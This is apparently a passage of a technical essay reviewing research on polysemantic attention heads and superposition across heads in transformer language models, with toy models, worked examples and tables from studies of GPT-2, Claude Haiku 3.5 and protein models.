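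Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a one-layer model with a single attention head and an MLP on sequences drawn from a 64-character vocabulary. Each character usually depended on the one before it, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space, the three most frequent), the next character was instead a copy of the one just before the trigger. For example, "ht" was followed by another "h".

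The MLP learned the ordinary character statistics, and the head learned to copy. At the three triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. At the other 61 characters, it attended to the marker at the start and wrote almost nothing. Guo and colleagues thus obtained a head that acts at three tokens out of 64, but their task had only one job that required attention, so the head's spare capacity had no other use.

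Protein models provide a better test because they have many heads and a tiny vocabulary, mainly the 20 common amino acids. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) studied several such models, mainly one with 144 heads, or about seven per amino acid. For 16 of the 20 amino acids, they found at least one head that put more than 25% of its attention on that amino acid. Individual amino acids made up between 1.3% and 9.4% of the sequences. In four other protein models, between 15 and 18 amino acids had such a head.

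This is clear specialisation, but a head that gives 25% of its attention to one amino acid may give 75% to others. Vig and colleagues also found that amino acids that evolution often substitutes for one another tended to get attention from the same heads. The correlation between how readily two amino acids substitute for each other and how similarly the heads attend to them was 0.73, compared with −0.02 with shuffled attention weights. This suggests that many heads respond to groups of related amino acids, just as a head for "keep" without a good sink would also respond to "keeps".

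Having many more heads per token doesn't seem to change this. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) examined how ESM-3, a newer protein model, fills in a missing amino acid in a segment that occurs twice. ESM-3 has 1,152 heads, or more than 50 for each common amino acid. Of the 149 heads that consistently mattered for this task, 43 favoured one or several particular amino acids. These 43 heads were mostly in the middle and later layers and contributed little to the final prediction. Neither Pomerants and colleagues nor Vig and colleagues tested whether any head responded to only one amino acid.

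I think a tiny vocabulary makes heads much more likely to prefer single tokens, but doesn't make strict dedication the default. In proteins, as in ordinary text, similar tokens often warrant similar predictions, so a head that handles a group of similar tokens can be more useful than one that handles a single token.

### Heads that make use of an absent token

A sink lets a head write nothing when its token is absent, but the absence can also be informative. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) trained a model whose heads use that information. The project grew out of Anthropic's toy models of skip-trigrams, in which the right output for a source token depends on the destination. In their task, the destination is always the same, and the model has to combine two source tokens.

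The tokens are the integers from 0 to 11. In the sequences that matter, the last token is 0, and exactly two earlier tokens are from 1 to 4. The model must predict a number that depends on this pair, regardless of order. For example, the answer is 3 if the two tokens are 1 and 4, and 7 if both are 3. Ten pairs are possible, six with two different tokens and four with the same token twice, and each has its own answer. The other training sequences are noise, random integers from 5 to 11.

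The main model had one attention layer with two heads, each with a head dimension of 5, and no MLP or normalisation. It solved the task perfectly. Each head put its attention on just one of the two important tokens, according to a fixed order of preference:

- Head 0 attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1.
- Head 1 attended to 1 if it was present, otherwise to 4, then 3, then 2.

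The two heads prioritize the important tokens in exactly opposite orders, so whenever a sequence contains two different important tokens, each head attends to a different one.

The order of preference also means that attention to one token reveals something about the rest of the sequence. If head 0 attends to 4, there can't be a 2 or a 3, because the head would have attended to it instead. The only possible pairs are 1 with 4, and 4 with 4. The head's OV circuit takes advantage of this by raising the logits only for answers that are still possible. Written out in full, the scheme is as follows:

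| Token attended to | Pairs that head 0 supports | Pairs that head 1 supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1 | 1–1, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 |
| 2 | 1–2, 2–2, 2–3, 2–4 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 1–3, 3–3, 3–4 | 2–3, 3–3 |
| 4 | 1–4, 4–4 | 2–4, 3–4, 4–4 |

In a sequence that contains 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3, head 1 attends to 4, and each head supports three pairs. Only 3–4 is on both lists, so both heads boost its answer and it scores highest. The same check works for all ten pairs. The trained heads approximately followed this scheme. When a head attended to its first choice, it boosted the possible answers roughly equally.

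Head 0 attends to 2 whenever 2 is present, but that happens in only four of the ten pairs (1–2, 2–2, 2–3 and 2–4). In the other six, it attends to a different token and writes something useful, so the name "2 head" would describe only part of what it does. If the two tokens are drawn independently and uniformly from the four, each mixed pair is twice as likely as each repeated one, and head 0 attends to 2 in seven of 16 cases, to 3 in five, to 4 in three and to 1 in one.

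Head 0 is also least informative when it attends to 2, the token that gets its strongest attention. Four answers remain possible in that case, compared with only one when it attends to 1, the token that gets its weakest. A researcher who labelled the head by its strongest attention would choose 2, while one who labelled it by its most specific output would choose 1. Neither label meets the second condition for dedication, because the head acts for all four tokens.

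Greenspan and Wynroe also tried smaller heads. Two heads could solve the task perfectly even with a head dimension of 1, which leaves each head a single number per token. With dimensions below 3, training sometimes produced a different scheme, in which both heads attended to the same tokens to varying degrees. Greenspan and Wynroe found this scheme much harder to interpret and never saw it in larger heads. They didn't vary how often the important tokens appeared, so we can't tell from this experiment whether rare tokens would have changed how the heads divided the work.

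### One head is enough

Greenspan and Wynroe were surprised to find that a single head could also solve the task if its dimension was at least 4. A commenter on the post explained that the head attends equally to the two important tokens, so it needs no order of preference, and each token raises the logits of all the pairs that contain it.

To check this, let each token add w to the score of every mixed pair that contains it and v to the score of its own repeated pair. The head averages the two tokens' contributions, which halves every score and leaves their ranking unchanged, so we can simply add them:

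| Tokens in the sequence | Score of the correct pair | Highest score of a wrong pair | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different ones, such as 3 and 4 | 2w | The larger of v and w | v < 2w |
| The same one twice, such as 3 and 3 | 2v | 2w | w < v |

With 3 and 4, both tokens support 3–4, but only one supports 3–3 or 1–3. With 3 twice, both copies support 3–3 and all the mixed pairs that contain 3, so the repeated pair needs the larger weight. The head gets all ten pairs right whenever w < v < 2w. For instance, with w = 2 and v = 3, the correct pair scores 4 in the first case and the highest wrong score is 3. In the second case, these scores are 6 and 4. Multiplying both weights by a large number makes the model as confident as we like.

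This explains why a head dimension of 4 is enough. Each of the four tokens has a repeated pair that no other token supports, so the table of weights has rank 4. A smaller dimension could work in principle with a different table. For example, we could represent tokens 1 to 4 as equal-length arrows in a plane at angles of 0, 50, 130 and 240 degrees. The averages for the ten pairs then point in ten different directions. If the output vector for each pair has length 1 and points in that pair's direction, the correct pair always gets the highest logit, for the same reason that a query along the embedding of "keep" scores "keep" highest. Some of the margins are small, and training might not find this solution.

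In a reply below the post, one author agreed that the single-head solution is simpler when the dimension is at least 4, and was less impressed by the work in retrospect. The author also accepted that interference between heads isn't enough to establish superposition, but considered the case of two heads with a dimension of 1 less trivial, because the model does rely on an order of preference there. The arrows show that it doesn't need one, since two one-dimensional heads that both attend evenly together supply two numbers, which is enough to place each pair in the plane.

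The trained model's behaviour is still informative because the model wasn't forced into it. The author reported that with two heads and a dimension of 4 or more, training still favoured the opposite orders of preference over the simpler method.

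## How one head can serve many tokens

In Greenspan and Wynroe's toy model, each head acts for all four of the important tokens. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small meets 50,257 tokens, and there are three different ways in which it could serve many of them:

- It applies one general function to every token, such as finding an earlier copy of the current token.
- It carries out several unrelated behaviours, each for its own tokens, which makes it polysemantic.
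- It distinguishes more tokens than its head dimension has independent directions, which is bottleneck superposition.

The same head can do more than one of these. In a small enough sample of text, any one of them could make the head seem dedicated to a single token.

### One function for every token

A head can find earlier copies of the current token without separate weights for each token. Suppose a first-layer head uses the same matrix for its queries and keys. The query of "keep" points in the same direction as the key of any earlier "keep", and in a different direction from the keys of most other tokens. The same is true of "doctor" and every other vocabulary entry. In the head's token table, the high entries lie along the diagonal, where the destination and source tokens are the same.

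Heads 0.1 and 0.5 in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and head 1.11 in the second, behave like this. Balogh tested them on 100 sentences in which a word occurs twice, such as "doctor" in a sentence about a doctor who examines a patient and then prescribes medicine. At the second occurrence, each head put between 45% and 48% of its attention on the first, on average. At a word that had not appeared before, each head put less than 1% on a random earlier position. The heads also found nearly all of the 35,998 repeats in a set of Wikipedia passages.

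In a text where "keep" is the only word that occurs twice, head 0.5 would look like a head for "keep".

Balogh also measured false alarms, using the 0.1 threshold mentioned earlier. Each 200-token text had 5 to 180 different tokens before a new one, and padding filled the rest.

| Different tokens so far | Head 0.5 | Head 0.1 | Head 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 62.7% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 97.3% |
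| 50 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 180 | 0.7% | 4.0% | 100% |

The two first-layer heads almost never respond to a new token. Head 1.11 responds to nearly all new tokens once the text contains 20 different tokens. With 50 or more, this test can't distinguish it from ordinary heads, which gave false alarms every time. A fourth candidate, head 3.0, gave false alarms every time even with five different tokens. It had looked like a membership test in an earlier experiment because longer texts also contained more different tokens. After fixing the text length, Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends broadly to earlier text.

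Balogh compares the heads to Bloom filters. A Bloom filter stores a set in a short row of bits. Each new item switches on a few bits, so false alarms become more common as the row fills up. The formula for a Bloom filter of about 5 bits fits head 1.11 perfectly. But the formula has two adjustable numbers, and only two of the five measurements are below 100%, so a near-perfect fit was almost guaranteed.

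The other two heads do far better than a 64-bit Bloom filter, which would give false alarms more than 94% of the time with 180 items. Balogh doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a head keeps a separate key for each earlier position instead of packing the tokens into a shared store, so nothing fills up. However, many weak matches can still add up to a lot of attention.

Similarity between tokens causes more errors than the number of tokens does. When a new token's embedding had a similarity of 0.9 to that of an earlier token, as "sections" has to "chapter", head 0.5 gave false alarms 37% of the time, head 0.1 58% and head 1.11 85%. At a similarity of 0.5, the rate was 0% for head 0.5 but still 17% for head 1.11. We would expect this from a shared query and key matrix, since similar embeddings produce similar keys. However, Balogh studied only the heads' behaviour and calls it an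 untested conjecture that the QK circuit performs the membership test. Researchers could check this for the two first-layer heads by counting the rows of the token table whose highest entry is on the diagonal.

These heads may do more than find repeats. Balogh replaced the outputs of the four original candidates with their averages and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeated words and by 13.0% on sentences without them, which suggests that the heads also help with new tokens. Alternatively, the average output may contain a weak "repeated" signal, which would give later layers false information at every new token.

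### Several unrelated behaviours in one head

It is much harder to describe the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as having a single function. Luger and colleagues identified three behaviours from its attention patterns:

| Destination token | Source token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last three digits of a year | The "1" before them | From "776" to "1" in 1776 |
| Later piece of a split word | The earlier piece | From "ability" to "interpret" |
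| Newline | An earlier newline | From the end of one line to the end of a previous one |

The first behaviour exists because the model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit. Earlier research had found only the third, which the head uses to work out the length of the current line, with help from heads in the previous layer that count characters. This means the head is in an early layer but not the first.

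Different tokens might still produce similar vectors inside a head, so the three behaviours could be one. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs alike.

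Luger and colleagues treat this analysis as a source of hypotheses. Clusters can be far apart in a direction that doesn't affect the attention scores, and behaviours that overlap in the first few components can be separate in others. A more direct test, which nobody has yet done for the line-width head, would be to find weights for three new heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output.

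When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly from the three-digit ending to the "1" before it only for 1000 to 1986. Its features had suggested that it would do this for any three-digit ending. The researchers do not explain the cut-off, which neither the features nor the attention patterns had revealed.

For another head in the same model, it is hard to tell whether it has one general function or several separate behaviours. The head selects the right option in multiple-choice questions, but it is also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. Different features are active in each case, which suggests separate behaviours. However, the head's queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud instead of clusters. Its key weights also map the feature for "correct answer" close to other features that mark relevant content, although these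 features are almost at right angles in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one function, copying whatever the model has marked as relevant. In the same analysis for years in the line-width head, all of the closest features were about years.

### Why a polysemantic head need not involve superposition

A neuron in an MLP produces a single number that scales a fixed output vector. If a neuron responded equally to years and to split words, it would add the same vector to the residual stream for both, and later layers would need the output of other neurons to distinguish them. The direction of a head's output, however, can change with what the head attends to. The line-width head could write in one direction for the "1" of a year, a second for "interpret" and a third for a newline, so its output alone could be enough to distinguish the three behaviours.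 Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

They also argue that a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition, but this depends on the definition. Neel Nanda's glossary of interpretability terms, which *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes, uses "superposition" only for cases with more features than neurons. For example, suppose two neurons represent one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features are at right angles and fit into two dimensions without interference. The first neuron gives the same value for both features, so later layers need the second to tell them apart.

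In GPT-2 small, a head's OV circuit has rank at most 64, so the head can write in up to 64 independent directions. Its QK circuit can likewise hold 64 independent pairs of query and key directions. One head could therefore store 64 simple rules, each with its own directions, without superposition.

The rules would still compete for attention. Suppose two rules apply at the same position and each gives its source a score of 6, while all other sources score far lower. Each source gets about half the attention, so the head writes both outputs at half strength. If one score is 8 instead, that source gets 88% and the other gets 12%.

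This problem mostly doesn't arise in the line-width head because its three behaviours apply at different destination tokens, and the softmax runs separately for each one. Competition can also be useful because it lets a head attend to one token if it is present and otherwise to another, as in Greenspan and Wynroe's toy model. Luger and colleagues don't know how often trained heads do this, because they have so far examined only one pair of tokens at a time.

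Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split the QK circuit of each head in Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, into pairs of singular vectors. Each pair consists of a query direction and a key direction, is independent of the other pairs, and is ranked by strength. In head 25 of layer 11, the strongest pair responded to places, including phrases such as "from" followed by a location, and abbreviations such as NY and TX. The second pair responded to festivals and seasonal events. It made "pumpkin" attend to an earlier "Halloween", and this attention weakened when the researchers set that pair's strength to zero.

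The descriptions of these directions are less certain than the effect of removing one. An automatic method generated the descriptions from examples, and Cho and colleagues note that such methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions, and that a singular vector may combine several meanings.

Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head involves superposition, and they know of no confirmed case of superposition across heads in a real language model.

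### How common polysemantic heads are

The best-known estimate comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024). A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers treat the entries as features. Kissane and colleagues trained one on the attention output of every layer of GPT-2 small. For each of the 144 heads, they then read examples of the ten features most specific to that head.

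In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. They call the 14 heads only candidates for having a single purpose, because ten features may not reveal everything a head does. They could also have mistaken some single-purpose heads for heads with several tasks, either because they missed a pattern connecting a head's features or because the autoencoder had learned misleading features.

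The second mistake could easily happen. One feature they studied activates when a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again. They found hundreds of similar features for other tokens. A head that contributed to many of these features would seem to have a separate job for each token, but its only function would be to predict whatever followed the current token last time. Luger and colleagues criticise dictionary methods more generally for splitting such functions into many features.

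Kissane and colleagues checked one of their polysemantic heads, head 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested two unrelated tasks. One was copying digits, as when "Image 2/8" earlier in a text helps to predict the "8" in "Image 5/8". The other was predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. The researchers built a set of texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 hurt the predictions most on both sets, so the head contributes to both tasks. They didn't extend this check to the other heads.

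There is similar evidence for head 1.4 in a small four-layer model that consists only of attention layers. This head often attends to the last few tokens. At other times it attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, or from an indented new line to a line with a deeper indent. Researchers redirected its attention to the start of the text and counted how often the model's top prediction was still correct:

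| Behaviour that the prompts required | Normal | Attention redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to recent tokens | 100% | 80% |
| Finding what followed an earlier copy | 93% | 25% |
| Linking indented lines | 100% | 4% |

Heads with well-established labels can also do other things. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model's clearest "previous-token head" gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token and also attends to punctuation, brackets and newlines.

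Polysemantic heads can arise even when a model keeps the information for each task separate. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers that learned sequences governed by several independent hidden factors. The models represented the factors in orthogonal subspaces, but a single head could still contribute to more than one factor. Whether heads specialised depended on the process that generated the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

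Some evidence seems to count against the idea that one head has several functions. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write short Python programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the best program for each head had an average overlap with the real attention of 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. If one short program describes most of what a head does, the head would appear to have only one function.

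This doesn't follow, because many of the best programs for GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token, the usual attention sink. If a head puts 80% of its attention there, a program that always attends to the first token would score 67% on the measure that Hayes and colleagues used, even if the other 20% included several unrelated behaviours. Hayes and colleagues also measured the overlap on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, where behaviours such as completing web addresses would rarely have appeared.

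The 90% estimate is rough because it depends on human judgement about which features are related. But the experiments on heads 10.2 and 1.4 don't depend on that judgement, and in both, a single head mattered for clearly different tasks.

### More tokens than directions

The third possibility can arise even within a single behaviour. A head that has to tell source tokens apart can place the keys of 64 tokens at right angles to each other if its head dimension is 64. With a 65th token, some keys have to overlap.

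An example with a head dimension of 2 shows how this can work. We place the keys of five tokens around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and let the score be 10 times the cosine of the angle between query and key. If the text contains each token once and the query points at token 1, the result is:

| Source token | Angle from the query | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 10 | 99.8% |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 3.09 | 0.1% each |
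| 3 and 4 | 144° | −8.09 | Almost zero |

The head can select any of the five tokens in the same way, although it has only two independent directions. The keys interfere, since a query for token 1 also raises the scores of tokens 2 and 5, but the softmax turns a score lead of 6.91 into an attention weight ratio of about 1,000 to 1.

Adding more tokens to the circle brings the neighbours closer:

| Tokens on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Neighbour's score | Attention to the matching token |
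|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 3.09 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 36° | 8.09 | 77.0% |
| 20 | 18° | 9.51 | 39.1% |
| 50 | 7.2° | 9.92 | 15.6% |

Larger scores can compensate up to a point. With 20 tokens, multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise the attention to the matching token to 98.5%. But as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, large scores slow down learning.

Crowding also makes it harder to handle a missing token. If token 1 is absent from the five-token text, tokens 2 and 5 each get half of the attention. An attention sink with a score of 6.5 fixes most of this, taking 94% of the attention when token 1 is absent and only 3% when it is present. With 20 tokens, the sink's score would have to be between 9.51 and 10, a gap too narrow to separate the two cases.

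A head can't attend to some combinations of tokens, however large the scores are. In the five-token circle, a query that gives tokens 1 and 3 equally high scores has to point halfway between them, which is where token 2 lies. The head can't attend to tokens 1 and 3 while ignoring token 2.

The same problem affects the output if the head's value vectors are also arranged in a circle. When the head divides its attention equally between tokens 1 and 3, the average of their values points in the direction of token 2, at 31% of the usual length. Later layers would then receive a weak signal for token 2, even though the head didn't attend to it. This doesn't happen when nearly all the attention goes to one token, so bottleneck superposition causes the least interference in heads that attend to one token at a time.

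A head dimension of 64 provides far more room to separate tokens. If the keys of all 50,257 tokens pointed in random directions, the most similar other key to a given token's key would typically have a similarity of about 0.49. With scores scaled by 20, a query for one token would give that token more than 99.9% of the attention in a typical text of 1,024 tokens. This helps explain how head 0.5 can recognise repeats across the whole vocabulary. Its errors come mostly from tokens with similar embeddings, which a random arrangement wouldn't have.

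Training can produce this kind of compression. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a toy model in which a head has to match two hidden variables. When the variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the model represented them in overlapping directions, so each one affected the matching of the other. The paper does not establish how often this happens in real models.

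### Why unrelated pairs cost more

Finding the same token again is unusually easy, because similar queries should match similar keys. A head would need more capacity if each destination token had to attend to an arbitrary partner, such as "keep" to "river" and "keeps" to "seven". *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) calculates how much more capacity this would take.

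If every token had its own dimension in the embedding, one head with a dimension proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size would be enough for any such pairing. Real embeddings are compressed, and in GPT-2 small 50,257 tokens share 768 dimensions. Each embedding therefore looks slightly like many others, and the head picks up a little of every pair that it stores. In Adler's construction, the score of a correct pair grows in proportion to d_head, while the interference is roughly

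interference ≈ (B / d_model) × sqrt(d_head × log m)

Here B is the number of tokens the head handles, m is the vocabulary size and d_model is the embedding length. Doubling B doubles the interference, and the head dimension then has to be four times as large to restore the original ratio of signal to interference. Giving half of the tokens to a second head of the original size also restores the ratio, but only doubles the total dimension.

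Adler tested this by training small attention layers on random pairings of 64 to 512 tokens, with embeddings of 16 to 64 numbers. Each token had only one correct partner, so no token needed to attend to several places at once. In many settings, several small heads still needed less total dimension than one large head, and the best number of heads grew roughly in line with m / d_model.

These experiments used the highest score from any head instead of a softmax. With a softmax, the layers needed a larger total dimension, but several heads still did better than one when the embeddings were heavily compressed. Several heads also had the advantage in a full transformer layer with GPT-2's real token embeddings. The theory doesn't rule out a better design for a single head, since the formula applies only to this construction.

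The construction gives each head its own block of destination tokens, with as many tokens per block as the embedding has dimensions. Covering GPT-2 small's vocabulary this way would take about 65 heads with 768 tokens each, but the model's first layer has 12.

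## One rule spread over several heads: the toy experiments

Adler's construction assigns each destination token to a single head. Since 2023, researchers have trained small models on more rules than the models have heads, to see how training distributes the rules among the heads. Some rules end up in one head, and others depend on several. Researchers took longer to work out how the shared rules operate, and still haven't settled whether "superposition" is the right name for them.

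### Rules that share a source token

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan suggested that heads could show the same kind of superposition as the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. To test this, they trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The embeddings and unembeddings were trivial, so the heads had to do nearly all the learning. The skip-trigrams all had the same source token but needed different outputs, for example:

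- 0 earlier, 1 now, so predict 4
- 0 earlier, 2 now, so predict 5

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call such rules OV-incoherent, because the OV circuit that reads 0 gets no information about whether 1 or 2 is attending to it. A single head that attends to 0 therefore favours the same output in both cases, as with the two idioms that share "keep".

Attending to the current token as well would make the head's predictions worse, even though 1 and 2 have different values that could help distinguish the rules. Attention weights sum to one, so the current token gets the most attention when 0 is absent. A head that raised 4 after attending to 1 would therefore raise it most in texts where the rule doesn't apply.

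When there were more incompatible rules than heads, the trained models encoded each rule in at least two heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan saw this by diagramming where each head attended and which logits it then raised or lowered. The diagrams were simple for a few rules but soon became too complex to read. The researchers concluded that studying one head in isolation can be misleading, although they didn't yet understand the algorithm the heads carried out together.

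### Two heads for many rules

Two months later they had an answer for a simpler model with two heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes an algorithm that learns a large number of these rules perfectly:

- Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had appeared. It raises 4 after 1, and 5 after 2.
- Head 1 attends to 0 if 0 is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head 0.

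Suppose that each head changes a logit by 10:

| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +10 for 4 | Nothing | +10 for 4 |
| 0 … 2 | +10 for 5 | Nothing | +10 for 5 |
| 1, with no 0 before it | +10 for 4 | −10 for 4 | 0 |
| 2, with no 0 before it | +10 for 5 | −10 for 5 | 0 |

With a vocabulary of 12 tokens, a lead of 10 gives the right token a probability of 99.95%. When the heads cancel, every token has the same probability, about 8%.

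The cancellation has to be accurate. If 0 is absent and head 1 gives only 90% of its attention to the current token, with the rest going to tokens for which it writes nothing, it removes only 9 of the 10 points. After a 1, the model then gives 4 a probability of about 20% instead of 8%.

This algorithm can add rules without adding heads. For the idioms with "keep", head 0 would make "mind" more likely after every "in" and "bay" more likely after every "at", and head 1 would cancel both effects unless "keep" had appeared. More idioms would take up room within the existing heads, because head 0 has to write a different output for each current token, and its head dimension limits how many outputs it can keep fully separate.

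*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes avoiding mix-ups such as "keep … at mind" with a new kind of attention whose terms depend on three tokens at once. The two-head algorithm can avoid them with ordinary attention because head 1's attention to the current token depends on whether a third token is present.

A real language model may need only one head for both rules. The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding uses only the current token, as head 0 does, so with learned embeddings it could boost "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". A single head would then only have to cancel these boosts when "keep" is missing. The toy models couldn't learn this because their embeddings were trivial. The argument that one head can't hold two such rules therefore applies only when nothing else in the model contributes.

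The usual way of finding a rule in the weights also fails for this algorithm. Multiplying the QK and OV strengths for "0 earlier, 1 now, so predict 4" gives zero for both heads, because head 0 doesn't attend to 0, and head 1 attends to 0 but writes nothing from it.

### How neatly training divides the work

Anthropic reports that in models trained on this task, the heads divide the rules between them rather than separating cleanly into one that predicts and one that cancels. For example, head 0 could predict after 1 and cancel after 2, while head 1 does the reverse. This works because each head's token table has separate rows for attention from 1 and attention from 2.

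*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes one-layer models trained to solve regression problems from examples in the input. With one problem, the heads split into positive and negative ones, and the model used the difference between their outputs. With two problems and four heads, each problem got its own pair. With two problems and only three heads, one head was positive for one problem and negative for the other. The three-head arrangement varied from run to run, so even this simple task has no single natural way to be divided among heads when they are scarce.

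Training sometimes produces a cleaner split. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used a simplified version of the sentences about John and Mary. Each sequence contained two different names followed by a repeat of one, and the model had to predict the other. There were six names and 60 possible sequences.

A one-layer model with a single head narrowed the answer down to the two names in the sequence but gave each a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads was always right, even though it had no more parameters, because each of its heads had half the dimension of the single head.

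Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions of the two names. The first head mostly wrote their sum, and the second mostly wrote the correct name minus the incorrect one:

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The match is approximate, since the second head also contributes something in the direction of the sum. But as in the algorithm with 0, one head predicts too broadly and the other removes the wrong part of the prediction. The two heads together implement a single rule that applies to any pair of names, so a rule can require several heads even when the layer has enough heads.

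### Whether this counts as superposition

Once they understood the two-head algorithm, the researchers at Anthropic were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least if superposition means "features as directions in activation space". In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe explain that they doubt the term because each head has a separate task, so the layer seems to be building a complex feature out of simpler ones.

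Whether this is superposition across heads depends on what we count as a feature. If each skip-trigram is a feature, two heads can store a hundred features that each depend on both heads, which would meet the definition. If the features are "predict from the current token" and "cancel unless 0 is present", there are only two, one for each head.

### Five features in two heads

In a January 2024 Anthropic report, Jermyn, Olah and Tom Conerly described a model that avoids this problem because they chose the features themselves. They generated five artificial attention heads and treated each as a true attentional feature. Each head had a fixed, random OV circuit and a new random attention pattern for every example. Both were highly sparse, meaning most of their entries were zero. The target output was what the five heads would together write for a random residual stream, after a ReLU set negative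 values to zero.

The model had to reproduce this output with two heads. It took the five attention patterns as input and combined them into two with a learned 2×5 matrix. It used the same matrix to combine the five OV circuits into two. Each feature therefore has two weights, one for each head, which we can plot as a point in a plane.

The positions of the points determine the interference. If m_i is the point for feature i, multiplying out the two mixtures gives the output before the ReLU:

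output = sum over i and j of (m_i · m_j) × (what attention pattern i moves through OV circuit j)

The terms with i = j are the ones we want. In the others, one feature's attention pattern selects what to read and another feature's OV circuit determines what to write. These other terms would vanish if all the points were at right angles to each other, but at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other.

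Jermyn, Olah and Conerly found a geometry that strongly resembled the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes how features in that earlier model can form regular polygons when squeezed into a few dimensions. A regular pentagon would arrange the five features like the five keys on a circle in the earlier example, with the same weakly positive interference between neighbours and strongly negative interference between the others.

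The researchers tended not to see superposition when the OV circuits were dense. They don't say why, but the ReLU is a likely reason. When the circuits are sparse, unwanted output mostly lands on entries that the right circuit leaves at zero, where the ReLU removes it if it is negative. Dense circuits have few such entries, so the unwanted output changes nearly every entry of the correct output. This resembles the result for neurons, where features could share dimensions only if they were rarely active together.

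Unlike a real attention layer, the model in this experiment received its attention patterns ready-made and didn't have to learn where to attend. If the points surround the centre, as in a pentagon, some of the weights must be negative, so a head subtracts one feature's attention pattern from another's. A softmax can't produce negative attention. The experiment shows that sparse attentional features can be compressed into fewer heads when the heads are free to mix them in any proportion, which is a weaker result than finding query and key weights that do it. Even so, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say in *Progress on Attention* that a toy model with attention features in superposition was part of why their team prioritised the subject.

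### Four heads and five rules

In their 2024 post *Gated Attention Blocks*, Chris Mathwin and colleagues describe how two heads could store three skip-trigrams with a shared source token, using a different method from the algorithm with a cancelling head. Both heads attend to 0 from different destinations, and both write an output.

For example, let the rules be 0 … 1 → 4, 0 … 2 → 5 and 0 … 3 → 6. The first head attends to 0 from 1, the second attends to it from 2, and both attend to it from 3. With invented numbers, the logits change as follows:

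| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | +6 | −6 | +4 |
| 2 | Second | −6 | +6 | +4 |
| 3 | Both | 0 | 0 | +8 |

The third row is the sum of the other two. When both heads are active, their boosts for 6 add up and their effects on 4 and 5 cancel out. If we remove either head, the model gets the third rule wrong, because 4 or 5 then has the highest logit. Mathwin and colleagues compare such heads to an AND gate, which switches on only if all its inputs are on.

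This is a clearer case of superposition across heads than the two-head conditional algorithm, because the third rule exists only as a combination of heads that also serve other rules. If each combination of active heads stands for one rule, three heads can store seven rules and four can store 15, although the margins between the logits shrink.

To see what training produces, Mathwin and colleagues gave a one-layer model with four heads these five rules to learn:

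| Source | Current token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |

The training sequences were random integers, except where a rule applied. One example is 11, 5, 4, 2, 6, 10, 1, 0, 9, 1, 6. The first 1 comes before any 0, so the next token is random. By the second 1, a 0 has appeared, so the next token is 6.

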